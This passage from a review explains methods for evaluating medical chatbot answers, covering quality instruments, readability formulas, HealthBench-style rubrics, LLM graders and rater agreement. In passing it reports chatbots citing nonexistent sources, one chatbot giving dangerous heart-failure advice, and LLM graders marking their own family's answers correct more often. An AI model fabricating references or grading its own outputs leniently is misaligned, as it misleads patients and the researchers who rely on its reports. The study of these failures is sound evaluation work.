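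The "not applicable" option makes EQIP easier to use on short answers, but it can change the score considerably. Suppose a rater marks 12 items "yes", 2 "partly", 2 "no" and 4 "not applicable". With each "partly" counted as half, the score is 13/16, or 81%, and the answer counts as well written. A stricter rater who marks the last four items "no" would give the same answer 13/20, or 65%. Researchers can prevent this by deciding in advance which items apply to which questions.

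### PEMAT

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) gives separate scores for understandability and actionability (how easily readers can tell what to do). Raters agree or disagree with a series of statements about the text, and each score is the percentage of applicable statements they agree with. A score of 70% or higher is a pass.

Stephenson-Moe and colleagues left out the items on audio and visual aids because the chatbots' answers contained neither, so no chatbot lost points for lacking a diagram that might have helped a patient. This left 12 items on understandability and 5 on actionability, but one actionability item, on calculations, did not apply. With only four actionability items left, a chatbot could miss one and still pass. All four chatbots missed the item on providing a practical tool such as a checklist. Meta AI also failed to address the reader directly, so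 it scored 50% and failed, while the others scored 75% and passed.

All four passed the item on using "everyday common language", but their mean Flesch Reading Ease score was 20, a level for college graduates. Raters who work in medicine may not notice words that many patients don't know. The Flesch formula has weaknesses, but such a large difference between the two results is a good reason to have patients read the answers.

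### The JAMA benchmark criteria

In a 1997 article in the medical journal JAMA, Silberg and colleagues proposed four criteria for health websites. A site earns one point each for naming its authors and their credentials, citing its sources, disclosing its ownership and conflicts of interest, and giving the date of its content.

All 25 answers in the biceps study and all 15 in the mastitis study scored zero. Chatbot answers have no human author and usually no date, so low scores were almost certain whatever the researchers asked. The zeros correctly reflect that readers can't trace the information, but identical scores can't distinguish accurate answers from dangerous ones.

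Newer chatbots can earn the point for sources. *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury* tested four chatbots in July 2026, and the researchers removed citation markers and reference lists from the answers before measuring readability. But raters need to check the references, because a rater who only looks for a reference list would also give the point to answers with nonexistent sources. For *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*, Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 in 2023 for answers with references, and 30.6% of the sources did not exist.

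### The Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease formula in 1948. In 1975, Kincaid and colleagues, working for the US Navy, adapted it to give a US school grade. Both formulas use the average length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

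Take a text with 100 words, 5 sentences and 170 syllables. It has 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × 20 − 84.6 × 1.7 = 42.7

grade level = 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59 = 12.3

A higher reading ease score means an easier text, and scores of 30 to 50 indicate college level. The grade of 12.3 corresponds to the end of high school, while US health organisations recommend about sixth grade for patient materials.

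Readability formulas give the same score for a text every time and need no raters, but they can't measure whether a patient understands it. "Stent" has one syllable and "hospital" has three, so the formulas rate the less familiar word as easier. Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the score.

#### Lists and headings

Chatbots often write in lists, and programs may count the sentences in a list differently. In the example above, the grade falls to 8.4 if a program treats each line of a list as a sentence and finds 10 sentences, and rises to 24 if it ignores line breaks and finds only 2. This may explain some of the extreme results in the *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery*, which reports Flesch–Kincaid scores of up to 26.2 for ChatGPT. The liver injury study avoided part of the problem by removing bullet points and numbering before scoring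 the text, although someone still has to decide where each sentence ends.

The two formulas can also disagree about which text is easier, as they did in Sriram and colleagues' study:

| Median | Web pages | Standard ChatGPT guides | Simplified ChatGPT guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level | 10.8 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Reading ease | 51.2 | 42.9 | 74.3 |
| Words per sentence (calculated) | 19 | 11 | 12 |
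| Syllables per word (calculated) | 1.61 | 1.81 | 1.43 |

The standard guides had a slightly but not significantly lower grade level than the web pages, but their reading ease scores were significantly worse. The last two rows are approximate because they come from solving both formulas using the median scores. They suggest that ChatGPT wrote shorter sentences with longer words. Relative to sentence length, word length counts almost three times as much in the reading ease formula as in the grade formula. When Sriram and colleagues asked for a sixth-grade level, ChatGPT seems to have mostly used shorter words, since its sentences were already short.

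#### Other languages

The constants in both formulas were set for English. Dolu and colleagues used the grade formula for answers that ChatGPT had written in Turkish, and they describe no adaptation or translation. Turkish builds long words by adding endings, so an ordinary word can have many syllables. The mean grade of 15.8 implies university-level text, although the panel rated the language as very easy for patients to understand. The paper also prints the formula with both ratios inverted. As printed, it can't give a result above zero, so the researchers must have used a different one, probably the correct one.

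### Instruments for AI answers

#### AIPI

Lechien, Maniaci and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and reliability of an instrument evaluating the performance of intelligent chatbot*, developed AIPI to assess chatbots on clinical cases. Its nine items cover whether the chatbot considered the patient's history, symptoms and examination, and how well it chose diagnoses, further tests and treatment. The developers avoided Likert scales to make scoring less subjective. The total runs from 0 to 20, although the stated maximum scores for the four parts add up to 21.

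The developers tested AIPI on the cases of 45 patients at ear, nose and throat clinics in Belgium. ChatGPT received each patient's findings without the doctor's conclusions, and physicians scored its suggestions. The evidence for AIPI is mixed. Scores given to the same answers twice within a week had a correlation of only 0.49, and the coefficient for agreement between two raters was 0.54. AIPI scores also correlated weakly (0.32) with an adapted version of a tool for assessing trainee doctors. The developers point out that the older tool was meant for people, but the weak correlation still leaves little outside evidence that AIPI measures clinical performance.

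They also cite as a sign of validity that a senior otolaryngologist scored higher than ChatGPT, 17.8 against 13.3. But the standard for adequate management was that same doctor's decisions, after two colleagues had checked them against guidelines. The doctor was therefore likely to score well even if AIPI was a poor measure.

AIPI's developers were among the first to reuse it. Lechien and colleagues applied it to 20 head and neck cancer cases in 2024, and two of the developers co-wrote *ChatGPT-4 performance in rhinology* (Radulesco, 2024), on nose and sinus cases. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* used it to compare ChatGPT 5.0 and Gemini 3.0 on 50 ear cases, which is close to its original purpose. *Artificial Intelligence in Rhinoplasty Recovery* (2026) moves further from that purpose by using AIPI, which it calls the "AI-based Integrated Physician Index", for questions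 about recovering from nose surgery. Items on forming a primary diagnosis fit these questions poorly because the patient already knows what operation they had.

#### QAMAI

Vaira and colleagues based QAMAI on a short form of DISCERN but left out criteria such as the author's professional certification. Raters score accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness. A total score of 6 to 11 is poor, 12 to 17 fair, 18 to 23 good, 24 to 29 very good and 30 excellent.

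For the validation, 27 head and neck surgeons from 25 centres scored 30 ChatGPT-4 answers to patients' questions, theoretical questions and clinical scenarios. The surgeons scored the same answers again ten days later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. The reported agreement between raters was 0.98, but this appears to describe the average score of the whole panel. If so, the reliability of a single surgeon's scores would be about 0.7, which is more relevant to the many studies with two or three raters.

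Scores on the six items also tended to rise and fall together, which Vaira and colleagues take as evidence that the items all measure the quality of information. A halo effect would produce the same pattern. The researchers did not test whether answers with higher QAMAI scores contained fewer errors.

Unlike DISCERN, QAMAI has an item on accuracy, but that item counts for only a sixth of the total score. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 on every other item gets 26 points, which counts as very good. An accurate answer whose only fault is a lack of references gets the same rating.

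Vaira and colleagues warn that their questions covered only head and neck surgery, but researchers have used QAMAI well beyond that field. In *Can artificial intelligence manage malnutrition?* (2026), three geriatricians used it to score ChatGPT's advice on nutrition. In *Enhancing patient-centered information on implant dentistry through prompt engineering* (2025), two gum specialists used it to score four models' answers. In *AI-Driven Information for Relatives of Patients with Malignant Middle Cerebral Artery Infarction* (2025), a team used it to score GPT-4o's answers for families of people with a severe stroke. The geriatricians' scores agreed well (0.84), which suggests that QAMAI can be reliable in other fields, but agreement doesn't show that their judgements were correct.

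### When an instrument is the better choice

A published instrument saves researchers from inventing items and covers topics they might forget, such as what happens without treatment. It is the better choice when the chatbot's text resembles the material the instrument was developed for, or when the aim is to compare that text with leaflets and websites. Sriram and colleagues' study meets both conditions. For short answers to factual questions, a scale or list of criteria written for those questions usually fits better. QUEST can help researchers write one, though it is a framework, not a validated questionnaire.

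Using several instruments does not make up for a poor fit. The studies of gestational diabetes, postpartum depression, fertility preservation and liver injury all used the same four: DISCERN, EQIP, the Global Quality Score and the JAMA criteria. Three of these have items on sources, so a missing reference list lowers all three scores. The liver injury researchers did not treat any of the four as a direct measure of factual accuracy.

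Accuracy needs a separate check against a reference standard. Two of the early cancer studies in Carl and colleagues' review, by Pan and colleagues and by Musheyev and colleagues, combined DISCERN and PEMAT with a five-point rating for misinformation. In Pan and colleagues' study, the chatbots' answers had a median DISCERN score of 5 out of 5 and no misinformation, but a median PEMAT actionability score of only 20%. The answers were sound but gave patients little idea of what to do, which a single quality score would not have shown.

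Researchers who have to adapt an instrument can keep their results partly comparable with other studies by publishing the score for each item. Readers can then compare the scores on the unchanged items with those from an older study of leaflets.

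## Checklists of criteria and automated graders

DISCERN has the same 16 items for every text, whatever the patient asked. With a rubric, experts decide for each question what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. They give each criterion a number of points, which is negative for mistakes. A scorer then makes a direct judgement on each criterion, met or not met, and the score is:

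score = points earned / points possible

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C. This is an invented rubric, with one answer scored against it:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care immediately | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +6 | No | 0 |
| Explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | +4 | Yes | 4 |
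| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 6 of 20 possible points, a score of 30%. The possible total counts only positive criteria. Without the aspirin recommendation, the answer would have scored 70%. An answer that only recommended aspirin would score −40%.

The percentage is a share of points, so 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the advice was correct. The score also depends on the weights, which the experts chose by judgment. If they had set the penalty for aspirin at 4 points, the same answer would have scored 50%. But readers can see where an answer lost points, which a single rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show.

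### HealthBench

OpenAI applied this method on a large scale in HealthBench, a test it released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that language models generated most of the conversations from types of situation listed by physicians. Others came from physicians who were trying to provoke bad answers, or from common health searches on Google. Physicians then wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria.

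The model being tested reads a conversation and replies to the user's last message. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many, such as whether the reply refers an emergency to urgent care. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the overall score as the average over conversations, each of which counts equally however many criteria it has. A negative average is set to zero.

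OpenAI also reports results for two subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the consensus criteria, on 3,671 conversations. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published in 2025:

| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

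GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench's Hard set, probably because its average there was negative. It scored almost 89% on the consensus criteria, so a HealthBench score means little unless the paper names the subset.

#### The grader and its agreement with physicians

The original grader is GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judges each criterion separately. To check it, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse these 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians (macro F1 of 0.709) about as well as they agreed with one another.

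Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. The physicians judged 77% of criteria met. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

Physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases, so matching their level of agreement is a fairly modest standard for an automated grader. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might therefore make the scoring more reliable.

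The check also left out the criteria written for single conversations, which are the large majority of HealthBench's criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, counted 35,028 such criteria among the 41,180 it used.

*MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with Gemma-4-31B, whose macro F1 against the physicians was nearly the same (0.698). Gemma scored one model 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus than OpenAI's published score, yet it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for single conversations. Two graders can agree with physicians equally well and still give different scores, so researchers should compare models only when the same grader has scored them.

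#### Answers written by physicians

OpenAI also had physicians answer HealthBench conversations. The Decoder reports that physicians working without AI scored lower than the company's models from September 2024, but could improve those models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. National Law Review's *HealthBench* gives the same account.

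OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A physician who tells the parent in the example to take the baby to hospital now would give the most important advice but score only 50%. Using an LLM as the grader may also introduce bias, because some graders prefer machine-written text.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later experiment that used physicians instead of an LLM as graders. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians'. This makes it less likely that automated grading alone produced the earlier result, though the physicians who wrote answers were still using an unfamiliar format.

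Physicians have done better when the task was closer to their usual work. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with AI systems that hold spoken consultations, using rubrics written for each case. The best AI system matched the physicians on triage, at 92%, but scored lower than they did on history taking (80% vs. 93%) and clinical reasoning (75% vs. 90%).

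### HealthBench's successors

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for models' weaknesses. OpenAI also included 3.5 times the normal share of the hardest conversations.

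Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% on its own and 59.0% in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for medical professionals. Since physicians also wrote the conversations and helped with scoring, the 43.7% score suggests that the criteria require more than a careful doctor would normally write, or that doctors disagree about what an answer should include.

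OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement from September 2026, gives newer scores, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that on 22 September the company revised the model's HealthBench values because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

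#### A developer testing its own models

OpenAI built both tests, supplies the graders and ran its competitors' models. It also trains its models with help from physicians, and describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries whose feedback on example answers becomes rubrics and informs how ChatGPT responds. It describes the group behind HealthBench in almost the same way. If the same physicians' preferences shape both the models and the test, OpenAI's models could have an advantage even if they have never seen the test questions.

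Even with any such advantage, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has also published the questions and rubrics, so others can repeat its tests. It points out that its models rank at the top of independent collections such as *MedHELM*. But GPT-5.5 came last of four systems when Feng and colleagues had practising physicians choose between answers.

#### Other ways to add up the points

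In HealthBench, an answer can make up for missing an important point by covering several minor ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. This rules out very incomplete answers, but an answer can still earn credit without the most important point. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, is stricter and passes a consultation only if the AI does well enough on all three of clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use.

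### How researchers check LLM graders

A physician who spent 30 seconds on each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would need about 400 hours to score one model, so an LLM grader makes such a test practical. LLM graders can also compare an answer with a reference answer or rate it on a Likert scale. Researchers check these graders by having people score some of the same answers.

The instructions given to the grader can make a large difference. In the review *Artificial Authority*, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) describe a study with 94 sets, each containing a medical question, a reference answer and an AI system's answer. GPT-4o rated the system's answers from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness. These were its mean errors, measured against human scores:

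| Instructions | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|
| First version | 1.20 |
| With examples scored by experts | 0.94 |
| With detailed scoring guidelines | 0.62 |

An error of 1.20 is very large. If the human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 3, a grader that gave every answer a 2 would be off by only 1 point on average. Even 0.62 is a fifth of the scale, and the error could be larger on new answers if the researchers refined the instructions on the same 94 sets. But in some cases the human reviewers may have been wrong. For instance, GPT-4o flagged an answer for including drugs that don't treat asthma, a mistake the reviewers had missed. Using the grader also cut the work from about six hours to 35 minutes.

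Graders are better at judging some qualities than others. In another study in the review, five models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, their verdicts matched those of clinicians for 98% of answers when judging agreement with scientific consensus, 68% when judging missing content and 49% when judging empathy. The 98% is partly because few answers contradicted the consensus, but the graders also identified nearly all of 35 plausible answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A rubric should help with missing content, because the grader only has to look for a named point rather than work out what is absent.

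#### MedQADE

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares nine LLM graders with ten physicians. The question set, MedQADE, consists of 3,800 German flashcards for medical students, each a statement with one gap to fill. Five language models filled the gaps, producing 19,000 short answers. Physicians and graders saw the flashcard's own answer and marked each model's answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge.

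All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. For these answers, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine, and each automated grader with the majority verdict of all ten. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Who marked the answers | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
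|---|---|---|
| Physicians (average) | 0.709 | 0.668 to 0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (best grader) | 0.694 | 0.619 to 0.754 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (second best) | 0.616 | 0.544 to 0.682 |
| Gemma 3 4B (worst grader) | 0.327 | 0.252 to 0.403 |

The best grader came close to the physicians, but its interval is wide enough that the grader could be noticeably worse than them. The graders differ widely, so one LLM grading well is little evidence that another will. The result may also not apply to the long answers that chatbots usually give, because filling a gap takes only a word or a short term.

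The physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. The two best graders never abstained, so researchers who want a physician to review doubtful cases can't rely on these graders to identify those cases.

#### Higher marks for heart failure answers

In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, Reich, Leverenz and colleagues (2026) had three cardiologists, three medical students and six LLM graders rate the same 300 answers from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities. The answers came from six chatbots, which each answered 50 patient questions about heart failure and diseases of the heart muscle.

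The LLM graders gave an average of 4.58, the students 4.10 and the cardiologists 3.79. The graders also saw much smaller differences between the chatbots:

| Chatbot | People's mean | LLM graders' mean | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 | 4.68 | 669 |
| Grok 3 | 4.23 | 4.59 | 671 |
| GPT-4o | 3.97 | 4.55 | 476 |
| DeepSeek | 3.79 | 4.60 | 300 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.72 | 4.58 | 227 |
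| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.55 | 4.46 | 346 |

The automated graders and the human raters agreed on the best and worst chatbots but differed on every position in between, although Reich and colleagues write that the graders "closely mirrored" the human rankings. The gap between first and last was 0.86 points in the human scores and 0.22 in the automated ones.

The paper says the automated graders' scores varied less because the graders applied the criteria consistently, and it calls automated grading objective. Consistently high scores could equally mean that the graders missed faults the cardiologists noticed. One chatbot advised a patient with sudden weight gain and swollen legs to drink plenty of water, the opposite of what heart failure patients in that condition need. The study did not separately rate potentially harmful content, whereas a rubric for that question could have heavily penalized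 such advice.

### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can't penalise a mistake its writers didn't think of. If an answer to the parent in the example recommended an ice bath for the baby, it would lose no points. Some researchers try to catch omissions by having physicians revise the rubric repeatedly. *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers Chinese online consultations, uses a language model to draft a rubric from the case and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria and wrong weights until they have no more changes.

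Other studies test whether a rubric scores good work above bad. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians chose the best and worst AI-written notes for each case and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note outscored the worst in all three scoring runs. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics to get 1,646 that passed, or about 3.5 for each one accepted. An accepted rubric could still lack an important criterion.

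Rubrics written by language models can repeat errors in the material they are based on. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) therefore instructs the model writing the rubric to check the reference answer's conclusions before turning them into criteria. For decisions that affect safety, the model must also include a check that the answer doesn't make a dangerous recommendation.

Physicians can also agree on a rubric that is wrong or out of date. Tying the criteria to a guideline with a stated publication date would make such errors easier to find. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion that it may reduce disagreement between physicians.

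### Long answers

Rubrics can reward an answer for mentioning everything that might be relevant. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 28,962 (70%) describe content to include. Each extra sentence may meet another of these, and it lowers the score only if it meets a negative criterion. But a patient reading a long answer may miss the one urgent instruction among many sensible ones.

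Human raters may also favor longer answers. In the heart failure study, they gave their highest scores to the two chatbots with the longest answers, even though conciseness was one of the nine qualities.

Researchers have tried several remedies. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length, and *MedRealMM* includes length limits among its criteria. *TeleMedBench* penalises the omission of necessary care and serious errors in additional recommendations. This approach does not penalise useful detail, but advice added just in case risks losing points.

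### Graders that favour their own family

A grader may mark too many answers correct when they come from its own model or from related models by the same developer. Philipp and colleagues tested this with the five models that had both filled the gaps and graded the results. Four of them marked their own answers correct more often than graders from other families marked the same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often, by 4 points. In five of six comparisons, graders also marked answers by a different model in their family correct more often, by 4 to 12 points.

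All the graders marked the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain these gaps. General leniency could explain part of them, because a grader that gives every model high scores would also give itself high scores. To separate leniency from favouritism, the researchers would have to subtract each grader's leniency towards unrelated models. Any real favouritism may come from graders missing mistakes that they would also make.

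Reich and colleagues found no statistically significant tendency for graders to favour their own company's chatbot. But the graders gave nearly every chatbot about 4.6 out of 5, so any favouritism would have been hard to detect.

Graders may also favour machine-written text in general. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human ones. A grader with that bias would distort any comparison between a chatbot and clinicians, and using a grader from another company might not remove the bias.

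Some researchers use several graders from different model families. Genovese and colleagues' review includes a study on general knowledge questions in which a mixed panel of small models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at lower cost. In MedQADE, however, the best panel of five graders had a kappa of 0.695, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. Philipp and colleagues recommend choosing graders from different families than the models being tested, where possible, and checking them regularly against answers that physicians have marked.

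## Who rates the answers, and how far raters agree

In most of these studies, a few clinicians from a single specialty score the answers. Yang and colleagues found panels of this kind in 51 of 71 studies, and only 12 used anyone other than clinicians. Of the 68 studies that described their raters clearly enough to classify, 47 had five raters or fewer.

Early studies often had just two raters. Lee and colleagues counted the raters in the 89 studies in which medical professionals scored the answers. Five studies had one rater, 43 had two, 13 had three and 20 had four or more, while 8 didn't report the number. Lee and colleagues consider two raters too few but don't suggest a better number.

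### Choosing the raters

A specialist is more likely than a patient to notice an outdated dose, but a patient can better judge whether a layperson would understand an explanation. Yang and colleagues criticise studies in which clinicians rated how empathetic or understandable an answer was, because the clinicians were guessing how someone else would react.

Clinicians also differ among themselves. In the coeliac disease study, dietitians scored ChatGPT's advice on diet lower than gastroenterologists did. *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, which had general paediatricians and children's lung specialists rate answers about coughs, reports that for every answer, at least one rater found a problem. The researchers didn't ask what the problems were. With a large panel, this result is likely even if the answers are mostly sound. If 20 raters each objected to a random 10% of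 answers, about 88% of the answers would draw at least one objection.

Many raters are also authors of the paper and may hope for a particular result. Jacobs and colleagues counted 93 health professionals, 31 patients, 10 authors or researchers, and 6 others among the raters in the 20 studies they examined. Panels ranged from 1 to 42 people.

Jacobs and colleagues also noticed that different groups preferred different answers. In a study of thyroid questions, patients were more positive about ChatGPT than professionals were, especially on empathy and satisfaction. In a dermatology study, non-physician raters were more positive about the clinicians' answers. But the review lists only three non-physician raters across all 20 studies, so the dermatology result reflects at most three people's opinions.

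Training can make raters apply the criteria in the same way. Huo and colleagues found that researchers described training the raters or standardising the scoring in only 18 of 137 studies.

### Physicians and lay people judging the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers. The answers came from three models, each of which replied to 30 posts from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. The raters didn't know which model had written which answer. The physicians were mostly still in specialist training, in fields that included general practice, radiology and dermatology. The lay people were about 25 on average.

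These are the mean ratings from 1 to 5. Higher is better, except for potential harm.

| Quality | Rated by | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
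| Potential harm | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers, while the lay people trusted all three models about equally. With only lay raters, researchers could have concluded that it hardly matters which model a patient uses.

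Lay people found ChatGPT's advice the easiest to act on and the hardest to understand. These two differences cancel out in the average of the three lay scores, which ranges only from 3.89 to 4.06 across the models. Afolabi and colleagues write that the lay ratings showed little separation between the models, which is true of that average and of trustworthiness. But the models differed more on actionability as rated by lay people (0.71 points) than on accuracy as rated by physicians (0.54).

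The two groups also didn't rate any of the same qualities, so the study can't show how much of the contrast comes from the raters and how much from what they rated. The results do suggest that lay people's trust is a poor substitute for checking accuracy. Lay people tended to put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate (correlation 0.47), but trust and accuracy ratings were not significantly related for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12).

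### Blinding and random order

Raters may score an answer differently if they know it comes from a famous product or from one the researchers favour. Huo and colleagues found that only 16 of 137 studies used blinding and that none put the answers in random order. The second count is slightly too low, because the 137 include the 2023 Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, which showed the answers in random order.

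Random order matters because raters tire, become stricter or more lenient, and compare each answer with the one before. If one chatbot's answer always comes first, these effects can look like differences in quality. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the chatbots' answers separately for each question, as Afolabi and colleagues did.

To blind their raters, Gandini and colleagues removed the models' names, their typical opening and closing phrases, and the reference lists, and gave all the answers the same format. Without the reference lists, the raters couldn't check the sources or give credit for good ones, as a user could.

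Raters can sometimes recognize an AI's answer by its content. In *Doctor AI?*, a small study of older patients' questions, a rater identified the AI's answer for four of five questions, partly because it contained superfluous information. Researchers can't remove this information without changing the answer they want to test.

#### Five systems that raters could recognise

Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) did not try to blind the raters in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*. They put 50 questions about treatments to three general-purpose models of the time and two specialised systems, OpenEvidence and ChatRWD. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and cites what it finds. ChatRWD analyses a database of patient records and reports the result as a new study. Anyone who had seen a few answers could tell the systems apart, and putting all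 the answers in one format would have removed much of the evidence the raters had to assess.

Nine physicians scored all 250 results after training on the scoring criteria with several case studies. For 44% of the questions, most of them considered ChatRWD's answer good enough to justify or change their practice. The figure was 30% for OpenEvidence and 2% to 4% for the general-purpose models.

Many of the paper's authors worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD. The nine physicians who rated the answers didn't, and the abstract calls them independent, but they were coauthors, and an author from the company trained them. They could recognise ChatRWD's answers, so they may have favoured it. Low and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for such preferences. They could have reduced the problem by having other physicians judge short summaries of each system's conclusions, all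 written in one style, but then those physicians couldn't have judged the original evidence.

### Measuring agreement

#### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two raters gave the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose two raters judge 50 answers, and each calls 45 correct and 5 incorrect:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
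|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 41 | 4 | 45 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

They agree on 42 answers, or 84%. But two people who each called a random 90% of the answers correct would agree on 82% of them on average:

chance agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

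kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The agreement score of 0.11 is much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1), and it reflects real disagreement. Each rater marked five answers as incorrect, but they had only one of these in common, so the ratings aren't a reliable guide to which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both raters had called 25 answers correct and 25 incorrect, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A low kappa can therefore be partly due to a chatbot rarely making mistakes, and kappas from studies with very different error rates aren't directly comparable. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), for example, an LLM grader agreed with human raters on 78% to 87% of mental health conversations, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

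Researchers can make kappa easier to interpret by printing the full table of verdicts and by reporting agreement on each verdict separately. In the example, the raters gave 90 verdicts of "correct" between them, and the other rater agreed with 82 of these (91%). They gave 10 verdicts of "incorrect", and the other rater agreed with 2 (20%).

Papers often describe kappa values with words such as "fair", but these labels are conventions. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, which falls within that range, counted as "questionable".

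#### Weighted kappa

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. The most common version uses the square of the difference, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points as 16:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference observed / mean squared difference expected by chance)

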